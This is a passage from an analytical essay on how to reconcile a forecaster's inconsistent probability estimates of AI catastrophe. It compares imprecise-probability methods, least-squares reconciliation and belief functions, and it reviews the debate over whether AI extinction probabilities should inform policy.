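The third rule treats each number as the center of a range and widens all the ranges together. With a factor of k, P(T) may lie anywhere from 0.8/k up to 0.8 × k (or 1, if that is smaller), and likewise for the others. The lowest permitted product of the steps is then 0.08/k³ and the highest permitted P(D) is 0.02 × k. They meet when k⁴ = 4, so k is the square root of 2, or about 1.41. At that point exactly one coherent assignment fits:

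- P(T) = 0.566
- P(M given T) = 0.283
- P(D given T and M) = 0.177
- P(D) = 0.028

The factor shows how rough a forecaster's numbers would have to be to explain the conflict. If they were all that rough, the forecaster would have no firm conflict to resolve. For example, Paul Christiano's answers of 33%, 50% and 66% on successive days span a factor of two, or about 1.41 either side of their geometric midpoint.

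Equal loosening is a less satisfactory way to produce a range. It gives a single number at its stopping point, so the forecaster must loosen the judgments further to get a range, and the four judgments don't determine how far. P(D) can run from 0.024 to 0.03 with a factor of 1.5, from 0.01 to 0.04 with a factor of 2, and from 0.005 to 0.08 with a factor of 4. The last two ranges go below 0.02, although the conflict between the judgments gives no reason to think 0.02 is too high. The extra width reflects imprecision in the forecaster's numbers, and a forecaster who wants to include it should choose the factor from evidence about how imprecise those numbers are.

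Nau gave a version of this rule that a linear program can solve. He was working on how to elicit probabilities as betting prices, and noticed that someone juggling many related bets could hardly keep all the laws of probability in mind. His program takes the stated prices, including prices for called-off bets, along with a weight for the confidence behind each. It then finds the smallest overall relaxation at which some distribution fits. Since the conditions must stay linear, it measures the misfit of a conditional probability after multiplying through by its condition. With equal weights, the running example becomes a search for the smallest v that satisfies four conditions:

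- P(T) is within v of 0.8
- P(T and M) is within v of 0.4 × P(T)
- P(T and M and D) is within v of 0.25 × P(T and M)
- P(D) is within v of 0.02

The solution is a v of about 0.0255, with fitted values of 0.774 for P(T), 0.367 for P(M given T), 0.160 for P(D given T and M) and 0.046 for P(D). Loosening the estimates by an equal factor instead gave a P(D) of 0.028, so the forecaster needs to specify the scale on which the loosening is equal. The result also depends on the confidence weights. If the forecaster gives the 0.02 twice as much room as the others on the logarithmic scale, P(D) rises from 0.028 to 0.035.

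The figure of 0.0255 is also the forecaster's guaranteed loss per dollar of the tickets' face value. The bets that guaranteed a loss of 6 cents used four tickets, which paid 10 cents, 25 cents, a dollar and a dollar if they won. Their face values add up to $2.35, and 0.06/2.35 is 0.0255. De Bona and Finger prove that the smallest equal relaxation always equals the largest guaranteed loss per dollar of face value. They also prove that the smallest total relaxation equals the largest guaranteed loss when no ticket may pay more than a dollar. In the running example that total is 0.06. The forecaster can apply it all to P(D), apply it all to the last step, or divide it between the two, so P(D) can again be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.08.

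Nau proposed that people using his program adjust the weights and explore the coherent alternatives until satisfied with one, rather than accept the output of a single run. A forecaster with no reason to settle on one alternative could report all of them.

### Whether values in the middle belong

The first rule takes the union of the distributions from each repair, so if there are no other routes to D, P(D) is either 0.02 or 0.08. The second rule takes the convex hull of that union, which adds every weighted average of the distributions, as Levi wanted. P(D) can then also fall between those two values, for example at 0.05.

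In the running example, sharing the correction among the judgments in all proportions gives the same set of distributions as taking Levi's weighted averages of the four single repairs. The shared repairs are the distributions that meet four conditions: P(T) is at most 0.8, P(T and M) is at most 0.4 × P(T), P(D) is at most 0.25 × P(T and M), and P(D) is at least 0.02. Each condition is linear, and together they define a tetrahedron. Its corners, where three of the conditions hold with equality, are the four single repairs. The weighted averages of these corners make up the whole tetrahedron.

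Nau counts a distribution as admissible if no other distribution comes closer to all the stated judgments at once. His criterion gives the same set in the running example, where the admissible distributions are exactly the points of this tetrahedron.

The averaging has to be done on whole distributions, because the conditional probability in an average distribution usually differs from the average of the conditional probabilities. For example, the repair that lowers P(T) to 0.2 has a P(M given T) of 0.4, and the repair that lowers P(M given T) to 0.1 has a P(T) of 0.8. Averaging the two distributions equally gives a P(T) of 0.5 and a P(M given T) of 0.16, rather than 0.25, the midpoint of 0.4 and 0.1. The second repair has more weight in the conditional probability because it makes T four times as likely.

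If a report gives only the lowest and highest values, it makes no difference whether the set includes the averages of its distributions. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, notes that a set of distributions has the same lower and upper values as its convex hull, which includes all their weighted averages. In his example, a man is about to draw a ball from an urn that holds ten balls in up to three colors. Only twelve compositions of the urn fit the man's judgments, and none gives green a probability of 0.25, because a quarter of ten is not a whole number. Including the averages would add 0.25 as a possible value for green without changing the lowest or highest value.

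It makes sense to leave the middle out when, as with the urn, the forecaster thinks that one of the four numbers is simply wrong and the other three are sound. A P(D) of 0.05 then corresponds to nothing they consider possible. If they think all four numbers are rough, it would be odd to insist that the whole error lies in one of them. Most estimates of AI risk are rough in this way, so the filled-in set is the better default. A forecaster who prefers the union should write "0.02 or 0.08", since "0.02 to 0.08" would suggest that the middle is included.

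### Why separate intervals mislead

A reader who has only the lowest and highest value of each number in the four single repairs might multiply the lowest values of the steps to get the most optimistic answer. The result, 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.0625 = 0.00125, is one-sixteenth of the lowest P(D) in any completion. Each low value closes the fourfold gap by itself, so a completion that contains one of them keeps the other steps at their original values. Multiplying all three low values applies the fourfold reduction three times instead of once.

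P(D) is never below 0.00125, so that figure is a valid lower bound, but the forecaster's judgments don't allow P(D) to be that low. Pelessoni and Vicig's *A Consistency Problem for Imprecise Conditional Probability Assessments* notes that lower probabilities obey only a weak form of the multiplication rule, in which the product of the lower probabilities can be smaller than the lower probability that all the claims are true.

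The separate intervals also permit the original inconsistent combination of a P(T) of 0.8, a P(M given T) of 0.4, a P(D given T and M) of 0.25 and a P(D) of 0.02, each at one end of its interval. Gilio, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo (2015), in *Transitive reasoning with imprecise probabilities*, call a set of assessments coherent if every value in each interval belongs to at least one coherent combination in the set, and totally coherent only if every combination in the set is coherent. The four intervals are coherent but not totally coherent.

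A forecaster can avoid both errors by publishing the four conditions that define the tetrahedron. These take up no more space than four intervals, and readers can use them to answer questions the forecaster never considered. For example, the conditions imply that the probability of misaligned transformative AI, P(T and M), is between 0.08 and 0.32. Multiplying the separate intervals would give a lower bound of 0.02.

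### Natural extension and its limits

The standard theory of lower and upper probabilities, which the statistician Peter Walley set out in 1991, has its own procedure for working out what a set of judgments implies. Walley interpreted a lower probability as the highest price a person would pay for a ticket that returns a dollar if the claim is true, and an upper probability as the lowest price at which they would sell it. Lower previsions extend lower probabilities to bets with any pattern of payoffs. Judgments avoid sure loss if no combination of bets the person would accept loses money in every case. They are coherent in Walley's stricter sense if, in addition, no combination of them implies a higher buying price or a lower selling price than the person stated.

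Miranda illustrates the two standards with a game-show contestant, Jack, who will draw a ball from the urn. One prize pays €10,000 for green, €5,000 for red and nothing for black. Another pays nothing for green, €5,000 for red and €9,000 for black. If Jack pays €5,000 for the first and €5,500 for the second, he spends €10,500 and can win at most €10,000, which is a sure loss. Suppose instead he would pay €5,000 for the first and €4,000 for the second, and would sell the second for no less than €6,000. He can't be made to lose for certain, but his prices still conflict. Whichever ball he draws, selling the second prize for €5,000 would leave him at least as well off as buying the first for €5,000, which he has already agreed to do. He should therefore be willing to sell the second for any price above €5,000.

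Natural extension makes corrections of this kind. It takes judgments that avoid sure loss and returns the weakest coherent bounds that they imply. Applied to the running example after all four numbers have been loosened by a factor of 1.5, it gives:

| Number | Loosened by 1.5 | After natural extension |
|---|---|---|
| P(T) | 0.533 to 1 | 0.533 to 0.675 |
| P(M given T) | 0.267 to 0.6 | 0.267 to 0.338 |
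| P(D given T and M) | 0.167 to 0.375 | 0.167 to 0.211 |
| P(D) | 0.013 to 0.03 | 0.024 to 0.03 |

For example, P(T) can no longer be 1, because P(D) would then exceed 0.03 even with the lowest permitted values for the later steps. Conditional judgments need extra care because their conditions may have probability zero. Pelessoni and Vicig use a sequence of linear programs to check whether lower bounds on conditional probabilities avoid sure loss and, if they do, to tighten those bounds.

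Natural extension fails on the forecaster's original numbers. Under this method, a price for a ticket is acceptable whenever buying at that price is at least as good, in every case, as some combination of bets the person already accepts. The forecaster accepts a combination that loses at least 6 cents in every case, so a thousand copies of it lose at least $60. Paying $60 for a one-dollar ticket on catastrophe can lose no more than $60, so that price is acceptable, and with more copies, so is any other price. The lower probabilities of catastrophe and of no catastrophe both become infinite. In terms of sets, natural extension takes the minimum over all distributions that fit the judgments, and it fails here because no distribution fits them.

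Natural extension can't repair a conflict between a person's judgments, because it can only strengthen them and the repair requires weakening them. Quaeghebeur's *Characterizing coherence, correcting incoherence* proposes a correction that weakens them and works even when they incur a sure loss. It starts with lower previsions for a finite list of bets and considers all the coherent sets of lower previsions that nowhere exceed them. It keeps the maximal sets, in which no bound can rise without another falling, and returns the lowest value among them for each bet. The correction makes no trade-offs between judgments, so the person need not say which one they trust more. The more incoherent the original judgments are, the less precise the corrected ones will be.

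Quaeghebeur's procedure covers only unconditional judgments, so the forecaster's steps have to be restated as joint probabilities: 0.8 for T, 0.32 for T and M, and 0.08 for T, M and D. Each exact number is then treated as two lower bounds, one on the claim and one on its negation. The corrected P(D) runs from 0.02 to 0.08, even with other routes allowed. The 0.8 and the 0.32 stay unchanged, so any correction to the steps falls entirely on the last one. This happens because the restatement has the forecaster assert 0.32 for T and M directly, which leaves only the 0.08 and the 0.02 in conflict. Restating conditional probabilities as joint ones therefore affects which steps are corrected, and a forecaster who thinks in steps should apply the correction to the steps, as sharing does. The procedure is also limited by computing time, which grows roughly exponentially with the number of bets. Quaeghebeur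 judged it fast enough for interactive use with up to five.

Bronevich and Rozenberg (2017), in *Incoherence Correction and Decision Making Based on Generalized Credal Sets*, turn contradiction into imprecision more literally. Their method splits lower previsions into a consistent part and a wholly contradictory part, keeping the contradictory part as small as possible. It then replaces the contradictory part with complete ignorance and returns a credal set. In their example, one piece of evidence gives sun a probability of at least 0.3 and another gives rain at least 0.8, with no third possibility. These lower bounds sum to 1.1, so a tenth of the information is contradictory. Replacing that tenth with ignorance leaves 0.2 for sun, 0.7 for rain, and 0.1 that could go to either, so the probability of sun ranges from 0.2 to 0.3 and that of rain from 0.7 to 0.8.

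The contradictory share of the forecaster's joint probabilities is 0.06, which equals the guaranteed loss in dollars. P(D) again ranges from 0.02 to 0.08. But the 0.06 of ignorance applies to every claim, including those outside the conflict, so P(T) widens from exactly 0.8 to a range of 0.74 to 0.86.

The two methods differ most when sources contradict each other completely. Suppose a project must end in success, failure or cancellation, and one trusted source is certain of success while another is certain of failure. Quaeghebeur's correction leaves success and failure open but rules out cancellation, because both sources do. Bronevich and Rozenberg's method returns complete ignorance, which leaves cancellation as open as the other outcomes. They defend this by analogy with logic, where anything follows from contradictory premises, and they think it is a mistake to look for useful information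 in such contradictory input. Their caution makes sense if the contradiction suggests that both sources are worthless. But if each source still has some support, as each of the forecaster's four numbers does, their method wastes evidence by discarding the point on which the sources agree.

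## Two rival answers: one best estimate, or no probability at all

Surveyors' readings of angles and distances rarely fit the laws of plane geometry exactly, so surveyors calculate the one map that fits the readings best. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, proposed handling inconsistent probabilities the same way. The forecaster with four conflicting numbers would then report one best estimate of P(D) instead of a range from 0.02 to 0.08. Other writers think people should stop forcing their uncertainty about AI catastrophe into probabilities, or that governments at least should stop relying on those probabilities.

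### Stated probabilities as noisy readings

Lindley and colleagues describe a subject who states some probabilities, which may be incoherent, and a coherent investigator who tries to work out what lies behind them. One person can play both roles by answering quickly and checking the answers later with pencil and paper. The key assumption is that the subject has, in some sense, a set of coherent "true" probabilities, which get distorted when the subject puts numbers on them.

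In the internal approach, the investigator uses the subject's stated numbers to estimate the subject's true probabilities. In the external approach, the investigator treats the stated numbers as evidence for revising their own probability of the event.

The internal and external approaches can give quite different answers. Suppose a subject gives an event a probability of 0.6 and gives 0.3 to its not happening. The 0.3 implies 0.7 for the event, so the subject has in effect given two estimates of the same probability. If both are equally reliable, the internal approach puts the true value at 0.65. For the external approach, the investigator also needs a view of how good the subject is at judging probabilities. In the worked example, the investigator starts at even odds and expects the subject's true probability to be around 0.73 for events that are going to happen and around 0.27 for those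 that are not. The subject's answers are more like those expected for an event that is going to happen, so the investigator's probability rises to 0.77. Lindley and colleagues also imagine a weather forecaster who always says 0.6 before a wet day and 0.4 before a dry one, so anyone who knows this can be certain of rain on hearing 0.6.

The external approach would be more useful for AI catastrophe, because most readers care about the catastrophe and not about the forecaster's state of mind. But it requires knowing how forecasters' numbers differ between catastrophes that happen and those that don't, and nobody has a record of that. The internal approach needs less information, but at best it recovers what the forecaster really thinks.

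### One number for the running example

The internal approach is simplest when the errors are independent and follow the bell-shaped normal curve, and the investigator has no strong view beforehand. The investigator then uses least squares, which means finding the coherent values that minimize the sum of the squared errors, each divided by its variance (the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far a reading typically strays).

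Suppose again that catastrophe can come only through misaligned transformative AI, and measure errors on a logarithmic scale, which turns the product of the steps into a sum. The forecaster has supplied two readings of P(D), 0.02 directly and 0.08 by multiplying the steps. If all four numbers have the same variance, the product has three times the variance of the direct estimate, because it collects the errors of three numbers. Least squares weights each reading by the inverse of its variance, so the 0.02 gets a weight of 3/4 and the 0.08 gets 1/4:

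log P(D) = 3/4 × log 0.02 + 1/4 × log 0.08

This makes P(D) about 0.028, and the steps also take the values that loosening every number equally produced.

Now suppose the overall estimate is shakier than the steps, with twice the standard deviation. Its variance is then four times that of a single step, against three times for the product, so the weights become 3/7 and 4/7 and P(D) rises to about 0.044. Other assumptions about the errors move the answer further:

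| Assumption about the errors | Best estimate of P(D) |
|---|---|
| Equal on the logarithmic scale | 0.028 |
| As above, but twice the standard deviation for the overall estimate | 0.044 |
| Equal on the scale of log-odds | 0.037 |
| Equal in percentage points | 0.072 |
| Equal on the logarithmic scale, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair | 0.017 |

Lindley and colleagues prefer log-odds to plain probabilities because they think people judge probabilities near 0 or 1 more precisely, in absolute terms, than those near one half. They also thought the choice mattered little. In their example, a subject directly estimates the probability of an energy crisis at 0.7, but the subject's conditional estimates imply 0.65. The reconciled value is 0.67 on either scale, even when the errors are correlated. But those estimates differ only slightly, and all the numbers are near the middle of the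 scale. The forecaster's estimates differ by a factor of four and one is close to zero, so the choice of scale alone can move P(D) from 0.028 to 0.072.

The strangest result is in the last row of the table, where 0.017 is below both of the forecaster's readings. Correlated errors could arise from a general pessimism that inflates all of the forecaster's estimates about AI. The pessimism enters the overall estimate once and the product three times, so it would explain why the product is larger, and correcting for it lowers both. This may be the right diagnosis for some forecasters. But it also means that the noise model can give an answer outside the range of 0.02 to 0.08 because of a correlation that is very hard to estimate.

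### Where the variances come from

In the 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage noticed that his own theory of probability gave no guidance about which of several conflicting opinions to change. In practice, he wrote, "we sacrifice the unsure opinion to the sure ones", but he knew of no way to make "sure" and "unsure" less vague. Lindley and colleagues intended variances to do this. They asked a subject to quote a range around each probability, and took the width of the range as proportional to the standard deviation. They link the width to how much the probability might change with further thought. For example, nobody's probability of heads for an ordinary coin is likely to move far from one half, but their probability that a thumbtack lands on its head could move a lot.

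A forecaster should do this too. Someone who would accept any overall estimate from 0.005 to 0.08, but would barely change their estimates for the steps, has a reason to revise the overall estimate to fit the steps and doesn't need a range.

The case is harder when the forecaster has no idea which number is the least reliable. Setting the variances equal is a substantive assumption rather than a neutral choice, because it treats a guess about the arrival of transformative AI and a guess about the chance of catastrophe as equally accurate on one particular scale. In Mark Kaplan's terms, a forecaster who has no view about the relative accuracy of the two is undecided rather than indifferent.

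Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, accept most of this. They think choosing the repair requires a higher-order judgment, such as an assessment of how far each number would shift on further thought. Those assessments may also be incoherent. Lindley and colleagues see an infinite regress here, which stops only if somebody assumes coherence at some level. They find that assumption reasonable because people do catch their own mistakes. It is reasonable for someone whose second thoughts are clearer than their first, but people's second thoughts about the reliability of their guesses about AI are probably no clearer than the guesses.

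The size of the discrepancy provides a partial test of whether noise explains it. If each of the four numbers has a standard deviation equal to a factor of 1.41, about the spread of Paul Christiano's answers on successive days, then the discrepancy between the direct estimate and the product has a standard deviation equal to a factor of two. A fourfold gap is two standard deviations, which chance would produce about one time in twenty. The range within one standard deviation of the best estimate of 0.028 would then be about 0.021 to 0.038. If each number instead has a standard deviation equal to a factor of 1.2, a fourfold gap is nearly four standard deviations. Noise of that size would almost never produce such a gap, so the forecaster probably has two opinions, formed in different ways, rather than one coherent opinion reported with noise.

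In Brown and Lindley's leading example, a US defense official wanted to know how many Soviet soldiers were under arms in Eastern Europe in November 1977. The official could multiply the size of the Soviet army by the fraction stationed in Europe, start from a careful study made in March 1976 and allow for growth since, or scale up a reliable figure for one part of Poland. The methods gave quite different answers and pointed to quite different decisions. It would be odd to describe these answers as noisy readings of a number already in the official's head. Averaging them could still make sense, because each method was an attempt to estimate the true number of soldiers. The internal approach estimates only the forecaster's hidden opinion, so if there is no such opinion, it has nothing to estimate.

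Lindley and colleagues briefly describe another approach, which starts from the set of all reconciled values and adds criteria to restrict it. For example, if someone gives an event a probability of 0.62 and its negation 0.34, the reconciled probability of the event should presumably lie between 0.62 and 0.66. They call this a viable alternative but doubt that anyone will find criteria compelling enough to single out one value. A forecaster who reports a range is taking this approach, applying only the compelling criteria and reporting all the values that remain.

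### Averaging the repairs

A forecaster who wants one number without estimating variances could average the single repairs. In the running example, three of the four repairs keep P(D) at 0.02 and one raises it to 0.08, so the average is 0.14/4, or 0.035.

This figure depends on how finely the forecaster divided the path to catastrophe. Suppose the forecaster splits each step into two, for example by asking first whether the methods needed for transformative AI exist by the date in question, and then whether anybody builds it. The six new steps still multiply to 0.08 and the overall estimate is still 0.02, but six of the seven single repairs now leave P(D) at 0.02, so the average falls to about 0.029. With n steps, the average is 0.02 + 0.06/(n + 1). A forecaster who treated the whole path as one step would get 0.05, and one who divided it into twenty would get 0.023, even if both knew the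 same things about AI.

Least squares has a similar weakness if the forecaster gives every new step the same variance as the old ones. With six steps, the answer on the logarithmic scale drops from 0.028 to 0.024. The forecaster can fix this by giving each half of a divided step half the variance, which brings the answer back to 0.028. A similar fix for averaging is to give the repair of the overall estimate a fixed weight and share the rest among the steps. A fixed weight of one half gives 0.05 however many steps there are, but the forecaster then has to justify choosing one half. The range needs no such adjustment, because its lowest and highest values are 0.02 and 0.08 for any number of steps.

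Defenders of a single number have a reply that doesn't depend on any of these formulas. They argue that forecasters must decide whether to change careers, which research to fund or what to tell a minister, and that whatever they decide, they will act as if some probability were their best guess. The defenders think it is better to work out that guess openly than to let it emerge by accident. Lindley and colleagues likewise describe the user of the external approach as a decision maker who "requires a probability" in order to act. The philosopher Adam Elga goes further and argues from a pair of bets that only sharp credences are rational.

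People do have to act, but it doesn't follow that they need a single probability. If a precaution is worth taking whenever P(D) exceeds 0.01, every value in the forecaster's range supports it. If it is worth taking only above 0.05, someone would take it at 0.06, 0.07 or 0.08, so the decision shows at most which side of 0.05 they chose. At that threshold, a best guess of 0.035 would have ruled out the precaution because of how the forecaster happened to count steps, and someone who saw only the 0.035 couldn't have known that.

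A single figure may still be useful to anyone who needs to plug P(D) into a longer calculation. Reported with its assumptions, 0.028 is a good estimate if the four numbers are equally noisy, but it is a poor guide to what the forecaster believes.

### Belief and Plausibility

Averaging produces a single probability by adding assumptions. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks it is a mistake to demand one. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) uses a die to separate randomness from ignorance. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those sides, the chance of a star on the next roll might be 1/3. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so your evidence for a star amounts to 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the chance could be as high as 4/6. If you knew all six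 sides, the three figures would be the same.

Lohn calls the last two figures Belief and Plausibility, terms from a theory of evidence that the statistician Glenn Shafer published in 1976. Belief in a claim is the strength of the evidence for it. Plausibility is 1 minus the Belief that the claim is false. Each expert's view of AI catastrophe then becomes a triplet of certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which add up to 1. For the die, the triplet is 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

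Very different triplets can give the same probability. Lohn converts a triplet to a probability by dividing the first figure by the sum of the first two, so an expert who says 0.25 might mean (0.25, 0.75, 0), which assigns nothing to ignorance, or (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), which indicates almost no evidence in either direction. In the second case the Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.997. A policymaker would want to know which of these the expert had in mind, but can't tell from the 0.25 alone.

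In the worked case, two imaginary experts are 0.15 and 0.20 confident of catastrophe. Lohn first has to decide how to treat the remaining 0.85 and 0.80. If they represent ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, and combining their independent evidence for it gives a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1.

If the remainders represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the experts conflict. Multiplying their figures gives agreement of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 on no catastrophe. The other two products, 0.15 × 0.80 and 0.85 × 0.20, add up to a conflict of 0.29. Yager's rule assigns the 0.29 to ignorance, so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and divides 0.03 and 0.68 by their sum, 0.71, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042. Lohn also tries treating each expert as only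 30% reliable, which moves most of their certainty into ignorance before the rules apply.

| What the experts' remainders mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |

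Yager's rule resembles the credal set because both express disagreement as a wider range of probabilities, whereas Dempster's rule and averaging leave no sign of it in the result. Bronevich and Rozenberg's correction is similar when it replaces contradictory information with ignorance.

The resemblance is weaker than it looks, because Yager's rule can produce conflict even when experts agree. Suppose two experts both say 0.15 and both claim to have no ignorance. A credal set built from their opinions would contain only the value 0.15. Multiplying their figures still produces a "conflict" of 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255, so Belief is 0.0225 and Plausibility is 0.2775. This happens because the rule was designed for evidence that points one way or the other, and it treats an expert's 0.15 as a small amount of evidence for catastrophe and a large amount against it.

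The rules do worse on the running example. If we treat the direct estimate of 0.02 and the product of 0.08 as estimates from two experts who report no ignorance, Yager's rule gives a Belief of 0.0016 and a Plausibility of 0.098. Dempster's rule gives 0.0018 for both, less than a tenth of the lower estimate. That would be reasonable if two independent investigators had each gathered strong evidence against catastrophe, since their evidence would add up. But both numbers come from one forecaster with one body of evidence, which the calculation counts twice. Lohn recognizes this problem and recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who have read the same articles. With equal weights, it gives about 0.040, which is again a single best estimate.

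Lohn acknowledges that the available rules can give varied and sometimes paradoxical results, and that none of them is right for every problem. The best-known paradox comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In one version, a project must end in success, failure or cancellation. One expert gives 0.99 to success and 0.01 to cancellation, and another gives 0.99 to failure and 0.01 to cancellation. Combining these figures with Dempster's rule makes cancellation certain, although both experts thought it very unlikely. Lohn also warns that after the rules have combined conflicting evidence, Belief and Plausibility may no longer be lower and upper limits on the probability. The figures that go into the rules are also as hard to obtain as any p(doom). They may be less accurate than probability estimates, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities, though Lohn thinks accuracy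 matters less here than conveying the risk clearly.

Lohn's practical advice is much milder than the mathematics. Policymakers would keep asking for probabilities, but would also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against. Both questions would help the forecaster in the running example. A forecaster with strong evidence on both sides has a conflict to resolve, and one with hardly any on either side should probably never have written 0.02. However, giving a Belief and Plausibility for each step wouldn't settle what to do if the steps didn't fit the overall judgment.

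### Keeping the numbers out of policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the numbers more strongly than Lohn does. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must give them a justification they can examine, and that a probability of extinction from AI can't serve as one. They consider the ways a forecaster might convince a skeptic.

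A forecaster could reason from past cases, as car insurers do with records of millions of similar drivers. Nothing comparable exists for extinction by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual substitutes, such as the extinction of animal species or the Industrial Revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster could also reason from a well-tested model. That works for asteroids, because physics connects the size of an impact with its frequency and effects, but there is no such model of technological progress and government. That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a long forecasting tournament in 2022, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the median among forecasters with strong records on other questions was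 0.38%.

A good record might still earn a forecaster some trust without any explanation, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic record can show that a forecaster doesn't exaggerate tiny risks. A forecaster who knew the exact probability of every event but never reported less than 1% would give one-in-a-million risks a probability ten thousand times too high. Yet these reports would differ from the exact probabilities so rarely, and by so little, that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be confident that someone reporting the exact probabilities would get a better logarithmic score. With the squared penalty that de Finetti used, it would take about a trillion. Understating a risk is easier to expose, because the logarithmic score imposes an unlimited penalty on anyone who gives probability zero to something that then happens. A forecaster who is unsure therefore has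 an incentive to report the higher end of what they believe.

The thought experiment is sound, but its strength as an objection depends on how large the true risk is. It shows that a track record can't distinguish 1% from one in a million, but a long enough record on events of similar probability could distinguish 8% from 2%. For risks of that size, the obstacle is the other problem they raise, that skill at forecasting elections or wars may not carry over to AI catastrophe.

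The essay qualifies its objection in two ways. The objection is empirical, so better evidence could in theory overcome it. It also applies only to public policy. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting AI risk as an academic exercise, or to companies and private decision makers using forecasts they find useful. The forecaster in the running example could therefore use a range to decide what to work on without contradicting their argument.

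A range is not evidence that the truth lies between its ends. If 0.8, 0.4 and 0.25 are unsupported guesses, the upper end of 8% is just their product, and careful linear programming won't make it more reliable. A minister who read "2% to 8%" as a scientific margin of error would be misled at least as badly as by a single figure, and perhaps worse, because ranges look cautious.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to the essay with *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. Hickman argues that everyone, including the critics, acts on some picture of where AI is heading. The critics call the risk potentially "negligible", say that restricting AI development would probably increase it, and recommend policies compatible with a range of estimates. Hickman asks how much the risk would increase and what range they mean. Such questions are easy to miss when probabilities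 are put in words, because people interpret the same words so differently. When an intelligence analyst asked 23 NATO officers what probability they attached to various common phrases, their answers varied widely.

Replacing the forecaster's numbers with words would make the incoherence harder to identify. Suppose the forecaster says that transformative AI is very likely, that misalignment is a serious possibility, that a catastrophe could well follow, and that the overall danger is remote. The steps are still in tension with the conclusion, but nobody can tell whether the forecaster is contradicting themselves or just using "remote" loosely. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that numbers can be misread too. Their example is Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission described a p(doom) of 15% as a techno-optimist's view.

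Hickman's evidence that forecasts are useful is less persuasive for this purpose. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and around 70% by February 11, 2022, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on February 24. The forecasts were a real success, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for events like wars between states.

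Aryeh Englander made a shorter reply to the weakest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, in the discussion on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that carried their essay. If nobody can estimate the risk, he argued, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restricting AI development would make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Englander agrees, but asks that the policies also help if the risk is high. They disagree about the burden of proof, which Narayanan and Kapoor place on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is why they examine the reasons for overestimating the risk and set aside the reasons for underestimating it. Someone who thinks that exposing people to danger without their consent also needs a justification will not accept this. Lohn's framework can also favor intervention, since deep ignorance produces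 high Plausibility, and Lohn expects that such alarming figures may lead governments to act more aggressively.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since kept the argument but moved some way towards Englander's request. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they write that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations" and that the effects of policies are uncertain in direction as well as size. They favor measures, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protection and research on risks, that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out wrong. They also recommend some measures, including open releases of AI models, that they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*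 objects to their willingness to class some risks as speculative and give them lower priority.

The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complained that the public hears such a figure as an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, similarly complained that the figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. According to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan did not respond to the 10% directly but published an essay calling for several layers of defense, including human oversight of AI systems, AI tools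 that detect attacks, and plans for restoring critical infrastructure.

That is consistent with their view, since most of those defenses would be worth having at 1% as well as at 10%. But governments can't pay for every precaution, and they have to compare precautions against AI with those against pandemics and wars. Calling a policy good "across a range of estimates" is justified only for the range somebody checked. If a measure is worth funding at any risk above 1%, a forecaster with a range of 2% to 8% can support it without settling the conflict, and a critic who thinks the true figure is one in a million can see which number to dispute.

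## How wide the range is for published AI risk estimates

The fourfold gap in the running example is invented, but published estimates of AI risk contain many real gaps. Some of the resulting ranges span less than a percentage point, while in others the top is hundreds of thousands of times the bottom. A range built from one person's estimates can describe what that person may believe, but a range built from a group's medians may not describe what any member believes.

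### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe permanently ruins humanity's prospects, through extinction or otherwise. Carlsmith divided the path to such a catastrophe into six steps and multiplied their probabilities. The company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with excellent records of short-term prediction, to estimate the probabilities of the same steps. The table gives their median answers as of May 2023. Its last column shows how high each median would have to be, with the others unchanged, for the product to reach the superforecasters' overall figure of 1%.

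| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: AI that can plan and act strategically becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 383% |
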